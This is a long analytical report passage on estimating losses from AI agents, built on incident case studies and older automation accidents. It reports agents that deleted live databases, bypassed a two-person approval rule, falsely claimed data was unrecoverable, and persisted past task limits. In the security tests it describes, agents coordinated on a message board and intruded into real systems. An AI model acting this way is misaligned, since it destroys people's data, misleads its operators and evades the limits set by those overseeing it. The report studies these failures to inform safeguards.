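*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's finding that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims. Allianz attributes this gap partly to the way insurers classify claims. An AI failure may appear under cyber insurance, product liability or the liability of company directors, and most insurers aren't set up to track the role of AI. Staff also use AI tools without approval, which makes that role hard to trace. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

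Claims may be missing because the evidence has gaps or because there have been few losses. Allianz sells insurance, so it has a financial interest in its view of the unseen losses.

Even lawsuits, which are public, are hard to count consistently. Trout and colleagues found 173 relevant suits filed from 2023 to 2025 in one database. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports more than 700 generative AI suits by late 2025. This fourfold difference is larger than the threefold growth that Trout and colleagues measured within their collection, so switching sources partway through could create or erase a trend.

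The main problem in estimating the worst plausible failure is that the chance of a report probably depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to become public. A true tail exponent of 2 would then look like 1.5. With 1,000 harmful failures a year and a smallest loss of $1,000, this error would raise the estimated worst plausible failure, at the 1% standard, from about $315,000 to $2.2 million. The bias could also run the other way, because a company has a strong reason to conceal a large internal loss and can do so if no customer notices it. If such concealment is common, the tail will look too thin in the public record.

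### What a database would need to record

Wang and colleagues list several facts that the two public collections leave out, including the agent's autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input and whether anyone could undo the result. To show how severity changes with autonomy and task length, a database would need at least these fields:

| Information | Why it matters | Current records |
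|---|---|---|
| Runs without an incident, at each autonomy level | Allows researchers to calculate a failure rate | Missing from both collections and the registry |
| Size of the loss, as a range if necessary | Measures severity | Too sparse in the registry to analyze |
| What the agent had permission to change | Separates the effects of authority and autonomy | Too sparse in the registry to analyze |
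| Actions since the last human input | Indicates unattended time | No field in the two public collections |
| Whether anyone could undo the harm | Identifies irreversible actions | No field in the public collections, too sparse in the registry |
| Time the task would take a person | Allows comparison with time horizons | Not reported in any of these studies |

Near misses belong in the database too, with an estimate of the harm each could have caused. They are probably much more common than large losses, and they would show how often a safeguard or luck prevented harm. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that worked.

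Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, a database shared by insurers, and a voluntary scheme modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports about flight safety. The voluntary scheme would help people learn from failures, but it would not produce a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its reports to estimate how often events occur. AI developers are better placed to count uneventful runs, since their systems already log agents' actions. Insurers know what they paid for each claim. Someone would have to link the logs to the claims without exposing customers' data.

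Even a complete database would take time to collect enough losses to estimate the tail well. The usual estimate of a tail exponent, a, from n losses has a margin of error of about 2a/√n. If all 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents had included a loss, and the estimated exponent were 1.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 2. At 1,000 failures a year, the worst plausible failure could then be anywhere from about $315,000 to $100 million. With 300 recorded losses, the range would narrow to between about $1 million and $6 million, if the agents and their permissions had not changed while the losses accumulated.

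## What individual incidents show

Incident databases rarely record what an agent had permission to change, how quickly people noticed the damage or what they recovered. Statements from the people and companies involved in a few well-known incidents supply some of these details and often contradict early press reports.

The incidents fall into two groups. In the first, an agent with wide permissions made a brief mistake. In the second, agents persisted with a task during testing and went outside its limits.

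### Brief mistakes with wide permissions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building a software platform with Replit's coding agent, in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted the project's live database during a freeze on changes. The database held the names of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech company's product goes 'rogue,' prompts CEO apology*.

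The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which was false. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function worked after all, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute what the agent had done and called it unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data no matter how the agent behaves. It also added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

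There is more disagreement about Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. In mid-December 2025 a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for about 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues add that Kiro was fixing a bug, had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems.

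Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In the statement, Amazon does not say how long the interruption lasted or deny that Kiro made the change.

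Both accounts of the cause can be true. The agent chose to delete the environment, and the access settings allowed it to. Amazon's explanation would clear the agent only if an engineer with the same access would have been just as likely to delete the environment, and the company offers no evidence of that. Its main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would help in either case.

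Later outages at Amazon's online store are weaker evidence about agents. In March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported problems with the website and app, according to Fortune (2026). A second Fortune article (2026) describes internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a person took the harmful action, and that incident was not an agent failure.

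The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is the best documented of these cases, because the customer and the hosting company both published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential problem during routine work and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token from a file unrelated to the task.

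Crane alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes. The newest usable backup seemed to be three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

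Railway later recovered all of the data, so the early reports of permanent loss were wrong. The ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company also keeps offsite copies for disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. By the time the data was recovered, the rental companies had already been through a day of emergency work.

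Crane says every Railway token carried full authority, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. By both accounts, PocketOS was storing a token with far more authority than the job required.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, which lists the safety rules it broke, and called it a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can produce a plausible account after the event whether or not it is true. Replit's agent sounded just as certain when it wrongly told Lemkin that the data was gone.

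The Swedish television case probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relays the claim that many hundreds of days of work were lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report had explained what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 later investigated, attributed the loss to human error and found no AI involvement. TV4's programme director also pointed to a failed backup.

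TV4's investigation is better evidence than Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, so this case should not count as an agent failure. It still shows how much damage a single deletion can do. TV4 has the raw footage, but the season needs recutting and will start in 2027 instead of November.

| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Swedish television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a software platform | Fix a bug | Routine work in a test environment | Unknown; TV4 denies AI involvement |
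| Authority | Could change the live database | An engineer's elevated access | A token for the whole account | Alleged access to the server |
| Time to do the damage | Not published | Not published | 9 seconds | Not published |
| Detection delay | Not published | Not published | Under 10 minutes | Not published |
| Who suffered | Lemkin's project | Users of one AWS service in mainland China | PocketOS and its rental-company customers | The broadcaster and production company |
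| Recovery | Data restored | Service restored after about 13 hours | All data restored, after more than 30 hours | Raw footage survived, but not the edit |
| What would have made it worse | Believing that recovery was impossible | The same access to a core service, such as storage | No offsite copy | Losing the raw footage |

PocketOS could easily have fared worse. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that PocketOS's case was very different, because its agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps a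 snapshot for such cases. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database and left the volume in place, the offsite copy might not have helped.

Crane responded within ten minutes, which was quick but still nearly 70 times as long as the deletion took. Railway now waits 48 hours before making any deletion final, a protection its website already offered but its programming interface did not. With that delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion at once, and even someone who noticed it a day later could have recovered everything.

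None of these mistakes required a long time horizon. Deleting a database can take a single command that a much weaker model could have sent. Greater ability may have contributed a little at PocketOS, since the agent got past a credential problem that might have stopped a less resourceful one. But the size of each loss depended on what the agent's access let it do and whether a usable copy of the data survived.

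### Agents that persisted during tests

The second group of incidents happened while AI developers or outside evaluators were testing what agents could do. The operators had meant to confine the agents to a test environment, but the agents reached real systems.

The largest incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Bouke quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the incident to impossible tasks, messages between agents and "model persistence over long task horizons". The agents were taking a security evaluation with 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

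The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest.

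These figures support OpenAI's explanation, but they don't show how much of the effect came from persistence. Agents probably spend longer on a task they can't solve, which gives them more time to look for help. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been possible but very hard. Reasoning for longer also isn't the same as working on a longer task. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to give agents the same impossible task with different time limits.

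Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explains that the models had instructions describing the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Bouke classes the task as impossible within the permitted limits in three of the four:

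| Agents | Event | Could they finish within their limits? | Did they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | May 2026 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | No | Tried to, but the command failed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Unknown | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic research model | 2026 | No | Only after reaching an unrelated system |

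The tasks became impossible for ordinary reasons. One model's target expired after 24 hours, and another model broke its own target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with a command that did not work because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. A company could make the same mistake if it told its agent to ask for help but didn't connect the help channel.

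Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests.

According to Bouke's table, the Google and Meta incidents and the one involving Opus 4.7 all happened in evaluations run by one company, Irregular. The similar failures by three developers' models could therefore partly reflect a shared fault in the test setup.

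Developers can also take a long time to notice this kind of failure. In another test, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September. People soon notice a deleted database because it stops their work, but an agent can enter another organization's system without disrupting anything. If the agent does harm there, slow detection gives the harm more time to grow.

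### Bouke's audit

For an audit, Bouke searched for publicly documented cases from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an agent had acted outside its limits or tried to. Bouke counted only incidents with an account from a developer, evaluator or public authority, and found 22. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. Only one, the Replit deletion, happened in deployment. Kiro and PocketOS are not among the 22, so the audit describes testing much better than everyday use.

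| Finding | Incidents out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The environment allowed an out-of-scope action to take effect | 20 |
| The test or system had open internet access | 19 |
| The agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help | 13 |
| The report did not make clear whether the task was possible | 9 |
| Several agents acted together | 7 |
| The task was impossible within the permitted limits | 6 |

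The two incidents without an out-of-scope effect were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test environment. The other 20 support Bouke's argument that loss of control requires both an agent that goes out of scope and surroundings that let it succeed. People usually write an incident report after something has gone wrong, so attempts that a safeguard blocked are mostly missing, and 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of how often safeguards fail.

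Some evaluations record blocked attempts. In one that Bouke reviewed, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment prevented the action in about half of the runs with an attempt. In another evaluation, a strict policy blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials, after which agents often ran out of time or gave wrong answers when they could have stopped early. These rates depend heavily on the tests, but they suggest that blocked attempts could be common enough to be counted long before an attempt succeeds.

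The count of impossible tasks is less reliable than the other figures. A second reader classified the 22 incidents independently and agreed with the first on whether the task was possible in only 55% of them, compared with 77% on whether the agent stopped. In most disagreements, one reader gave a definite answer and the other chose "unknown". The true number of impossible tasks could be well above six.

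Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 87 recorded out-of-scope actions or other violations of the task's rules, 26 treated stopping safely as a full outcome of its own, and only 20 did both. Only 23 distinguished, even partly, between attempts that the environment blocked and attempts that succeeded. From the other 79, a developer can't tell whether an agent behaved well or its permissions stopped it from misbehaving. The difference matters when a customer deploys the agent with looser permissions.

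### What the tests imply for deployed agents

These incidents probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. The agents were taking security tests, which often involve attacking a target, and few companies give agents that kind of work. Some of the agents had also been told that the targets were simulated. Bouke notes that Google's Gemini stopped its attacks after it identified the systems it had reached as real, and a deployed agent usually has clear evidence that its surroundings are real.

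Other differences make deployment more dangerous. Many deployed agents are deliberately given internet access and working credentials, which the test agents mostly had by mistake. Deployed agents also do far more tasks, and a small company is unlikely to examine its logs as closely as an AI developer investigating an incident.

Agents also face impossible tasks outside security tests. Bouke quotes another OpenAI report, on agents that made unauthorized changes and passed messages to one another during training. According to the report, they did so when tasks were impossible, specifically because required files were missing. Missing files, expired passwords and broken links are common in office work. The PocketOS agent met a similar obstacle, a credential that did not match, and went outside its task to get around it.

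Even a low rate could produce many incidents. Suppose agents do a million long tasks a year, 1% of the tasks turn out to be impossible, and one impossible task in 1,000 leads to an out-of-scope action that takes effect. There would then be ten such actions a year. These figures are invented, and most of the ten actions might do little harm. The test incidents make it plausible that the real number is above zero, but they can't be used to estimate it because nobody has published how many comparable runs ended safely.

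### How task length affects each kind of loss

When an agent with wide permissions makes a brief mistake, the length of its task has little direct effect on the loss. If the PocketOS agent had been working for a week, the deletion would still have taken nine seconds and destroyed the same data. A longer task may give an agent more chances to make such a mistake, but an operator can limit the damage from each one by narrowing the agent's credentials, delaying deletions and keeping a backup the agent can't reach.

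Persistence depends much more directly on task length. In Bouke's model, an agent that can neither finish its task nor stop gets another chance to escape with every extra attempt. As agents become able to work productively for longer, operators have less reason to cut them off early. Greater ability offsets the added risk on tasks the agent can finish, but the risk grows if people respond by assigning harder tasks where agents still meet obstacles they can't overcome.

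The two groups also differ in how well an operator can calculate the most an agent could destroy. At PocketOS, someone who checked what the token allowed could have foreseen the loss, but the Hugging Face intrusion went beyond the agents' permissions. When agents persist, even a cap on the operator's accounts may not limit the total loss, because other organizations can suffer part of it.

This division is imperfect. The PocketOS agent looked for a way past an obstacle, as the test agents did, but it needed only seconds because it could reach such a powerful token. With narrower credentials it might have stopped or kept looking, so wide permissions can hide an agent's tendency to persist.

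### The largest documented loss

None of the statements about these incidents gives a loss in money. The only sum in the parties' accounts is $57,000, which Crane says an agent's deletion of a content management system cost in a separate case. If a catastrophe means a loss of $1 billion, that loss would have to be about 17,500 times larger to qualify.

Some incidents have larger figures, but none clearly shows an AI agent causing a loss that large on its own. Assuming the Swedish season took 1,000 days of work at $1,000 a day, replacing all of it would cost $1 million, a thousandth of the threshold, and TV4 denies that an agent deleted it. The mistaken technician visits in Australia in 2018 allegedly cost millions, but an older kind of automated system caused them. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 passed the threshold, but the FBI blamed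 North Korean hackers, who had hijacked an AI tool as one step in an attack they planned themselves.

The largest documented accident by a modern agent therefore appears to have cost between tens of thousands of dollars and the low millions, hundreds to many thousands of times less than a catastrophe. The range is wide because companies rarely publish their losses. Even a reliable figure would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on the tail exponent. Under the power-law model described earlier, a loss 17,500 times as large as another is 17,500 times as rare if the exponent is 1, and about 300 million times as rare if it is 2.

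The Kiro outage shows how much the damage depends on which systems an agent can affect. It took down Cost Explorer, a reporting tool, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. GeekWire reports that AWS took in $35.6 billion in a quarter, or about $16 million an hour. A 13-hour outage of every service in one average region would interrupt about $5 million of that revenue, and an outage across all 39 regions about $210 million, not counting customers' losses from their own downtime.

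## What agents control in finance, infrastructure and operations

A mistake like the one behind the Kiro outage would do far more damage in the systems run by banks, power grid operators and software suppliers. How much more depends on what these companies let agents do and what would stop a failure from spreading. The closest comparisons are accidents with older automation.

### Agents that trade, pay and buy

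Financial firms are adopting agents quickly but still restrict what the agents can do alone. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge survey said they were actively adopting agents. Firms use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

The most detailed official account is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, found little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for internal operations.

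One large bank has an agent that continuously looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year. The bank processes millions of payments a day, so a bad rule could block many legitimate ones before anyone withdrew it. Approval prevents this only if the analysts have time to examine each rule, and they have less time for each one as the agent proposes more.

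The Financial Stability Board expects real-time human monitoring to become impractical as firms use more agents, since one agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes this as a push towards automated monitors. These monitors would be faster than people, but one built on the same model as the agent might miss the same mistakes.

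Consumer agents each control less money but have many more users. In November 2026 OpenAI gave its personal agents, called dots, a way to pay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet is available only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, but Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

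The agents are reaching users faster than the wallet is. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large organizations, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI describes them as assistants that can take on ongoing responsibilities.

Users currently approve each purchase, which keeps a fault shared by many agents from becoming expensive. If ten million people later let their agents spend up to $200 without asking, and a faulty update made 1% of those agents spend the full $200 on the wrong thing, the total would be $20 million before refunds. No single customer would lose much, and card disputes would recover some of the money.

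Some services already give agents wider authority. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched a product in August that lets agents trade on users' accounts. *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the product as having no loss limits except those that users set on their subaccounts. If that is right, a user who sets none could lose everything the agent can trade.

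### Knight Capital and the flash crash

The most expensive comparable accident in finance happened on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission later traced the error to a software update. A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers, and the eighth still held an old, unused function that the update accidentally switched on. That function kept sending orders even though earlier ones had gone through. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function there too.

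Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The system built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

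The loss stopped growing once Knight shut the system down and sold the positions. Knight's capital and a $400 million rescue by other firms covered the loss, so the failure did not spread to its trading partners. The exchange canceled trades in only six stocks.

A trading halt was much more effective in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A fund manager used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts that track the US share market. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point.

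The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The pause worked because the exchange enforced it regardless of what the traders' programs did. Knight's limit depended on a person noticing that it had been exceeded. A company that sets a trading agent's budget only in its instructions has the same weakness as Knight. Having its broker reject any order over the budget would give it a safeguard closer to the exchange's pause. Neither accident required a long task, since both programs did simple things very quickly.

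### The Binance theft

Payments outside an exchange often have no equivalent pause. Thieves used a hijacked AI tool as one step in stealing about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance on 29 October 2026.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they lured another engineer into a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against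 the service that approves withdrawals.

AP's *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) reported that a US blockchain firm suspected a North Korean unit of the theft. The FBI agreed, and North Korea denies it.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames staff who let AI write software for them, and says the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But the engineer downloaded a tampered copy of an ordinary developer program through a malicious advertisement, which someone looking for any other software could also have clicked.

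Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the attackers used the victim's own AI. He told the newspaper that the other steps were classic hacking and that "none of it required a model". His account fits the timeline better than Landymore's headline does, but it doesn't settle whether the attackers needed the AI tool. That depends on what the tool had permission to do and whether they could have reached the two developers' computers without it.

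The theft is better evidence of how much money someone can move with one set of permissions. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. That would be around $300 million a minute, or 30 times Knight's rate of loss. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) says that unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Both accounts can be true if the thieves took the largest sums first.

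The companies that issue digital dollars limited the damage by freezing stolen coins. Novaknown reports that about $1.8 billion was frozen within 40 minutes of the main theft. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, puts the amount at over $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, and Constantin reports that the total frozen or intercepted had reached $2.85 billion by 3 November. About $2.4 billion sat in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that can freeze them. If an agent accidentally sent the same coins to the wrong address, recovery would face the same limits, though an honest recipient might return them.

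### Power grids and other infrastructure

Official guidance recommends giving agents much less authority over physical equipment. In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Australia and several other countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also say that people should remain responsible for safety and that operators should be able to run a plant without the AI. They suggest sending any data an AI system needs out of the control network, so that the AI has no permanent connection into that network.

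The guidance describes what the agencies want utilities to do, but there is less public evidence of what utilities actually do. Narrower AI systems control some equipment. In 2018 Google let one adjust the cooling in its data centers directly, while the local control system checked each instruction against safety limits and operators could take back control at any time. A general-purpose agent with a login to the same network might be able to change many more settings than this kind of system, which can only change a few.

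Keeping agents in an advisory role removes only some of the danger, as the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 illustrates. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and the operators didn't know for more than an hour. During that time, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down without triggering an alarm. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its own monitoring tool was down for much of the afternoon, partly because someone had forgotten to turn its automatic mode back on after a repair.

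Just after 4:05 p.m. another major line shut down under the extra load, and the failure spread across eight US states and Ontario within minutes. About 50 million people lost power, some for up to four days. The joint US and Canadian investigation cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It also found that operators could have prevented the spread by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed, about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually cut off.

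Automatic switches stopped the blackout from growing by disconnecting lines and power plants. This split the network into pieces, some of which had enough generation to keep running. Quebec kept its power because its links to neighboring grids do not synchronize it with them. Several switches also did some harm by disconnecting lines that were overloaded but undamaged, which pushed the load onto other lines.

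The alarm software had no power to open a circuit breaker. An agent that only sorts alarms for a control room could cause the same kind of delay by wrongly dismissing the warnings about three failing lines. Someone who looked only at its permissions would conclude that it could do no physical damage. The worst plausible failure of an advisory agent therefore depends on whether operators have another way to notice a problem, such as an alarm that doesn't pass through the agent.

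Longer tasks could make such reliance more common. An operator can check an agent's answer to a single question, but may stop looking at the raw alarms when the agent watches the grid for a whole shift.

### Cloud systems and software updates

Agents have advanced furthest in software. The Financial Stability Board describes an international insurer whose developers used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025. Code does little harm until someone deploys it, but some agents can also change live systems, as in the Kiro and PocketOS cases.

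Older failures show that the damage from a faulty update depends more on how many computers it reaches than on its size. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The program expected 21 pieces of information but received 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

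CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected, as were those running other operating systems. But withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the update to every customer at once. It now releases such files in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines first.

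Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began with two automated programs that maintained the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. One program was running late and overwrote the current address record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as out of date, which left the database with no address. The software could not repair this state, so engineers restored the record by hand, which took about three hours. The services that depended on the database took until about 15 hours after the outage began to recover. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

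Amazon runs its regions separately, which kept most of the damage in one region in Virginia. Customers elsewhere still had trouble if they used services that depended on that region. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide until it could correct the flaw, because the same two programs ran in other regions.

In both accidents, thousands of companies depended on one component. An agent at an ordinary company can take down that company's website, while an agent with deployment rights at a supplier like CrowdStrike could affect all of the supplier's customers. The worst plausible failure would be thousands of times larger at the supplier, even with the same model and task length. Releasing updates in stages helps limit the damage from an agent's mistakes as well as a person's, as long as the agent can't skip the stages.

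### Borrowing losses from older systems

A forecaster can use these accidents to fill gaps in the data on agents. Perrier (2025) calls this method a lookalike distribution in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. The forecaster finds a similar process that does not use AI, takes its record of losses or delays, and assumes that the AI version will behave similarly. As data on the AI system arrives, they re-estimate the distribution and test whether it still fits.

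Perrier also suggests allowing for a few extreme failures that the older process never had:

F(AI) = (1 − ε) × F(old) + ε × F(extreme)

Here each F gives the chance that a loss stays below a certain size, and ε is the share of cases that come from the extreme distribution. Suppose that failures of an older trading system have a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing more than $100 million, and that extreme failures have a 1 in 10 chance of costing that much. The combined chance is about 3 in 10,000 if ε is 0.2%, and about 21 in 10,000 if ε is 2%. It depends mostly on ε, which no one can estimate from the older system's record.

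To demonstrate the method, Perrier simulated an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. One version of the simulation linked the stages with a copula, a formula that makes a bad result at one stage more likely to accompany a bad result at another. The other used a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between working normally, failing slightly and failing badly, with a set chance of each move. The results are in arbitrary units of cost or time:

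| Simulation | Mean | Level exceeded 5% of the time | Average beyond that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula version, AI lowered the 5% threshold but raised the average loss beyond it, so a forecaster who looked only at the threshold would think the business had become safer. In the Markov version, every measure got worse, including the mean, although Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean and makes the tail heavier. Perrier also built the rare disasters into the simulation, for instance by choosing a 2% chance of an extreme forecasting error, so the results could not show whether real AI systems carry that risk.

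The "extreme" forecasting errors in the example average about 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the errors meant to represent rare disasters are usually smaller than everyday ones. The example is useful for learning the method, but its numbers are not a sound basis for a forecast.

An older system's losses are the best guide to an agent's when the agent does the same job with the same permissions. For a refund agent that can only approve or reject requests, the losses from older refund software are a reasonable starting point. The comparison is weaker when the agent can improvise. Knight's system could send orders very quickly, but it could not have looked for another account after reaching a limit. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way past their limits, and no record of trading or delivery errors includes a failure like that. Since agents meet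 more obstacles on longer tasks, a loss distribution borrowed from an older system is probably less reliable for those tasks.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose that 100 companies each run an agent with a 2% annual chance of losing $10 million. If the failures are independent, the combined loss in a year has less than a 1% chance of exceeding $60 million. If the agents all use one model and fail only through a fault that affects every copy, the companies have a 2% chance of losing $1 billion between them. The expected loss is $20 million in both cases, and any one company's record would look the same in either.

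The Financial Stability Board warns that firms relying on the same models or data could react in the same way, which might make a market fall worse. It also says suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A model update could therefore reach many firms on the same day, as the CrowdStrike file did, but its effects would be harder to spot than a crashed computer.

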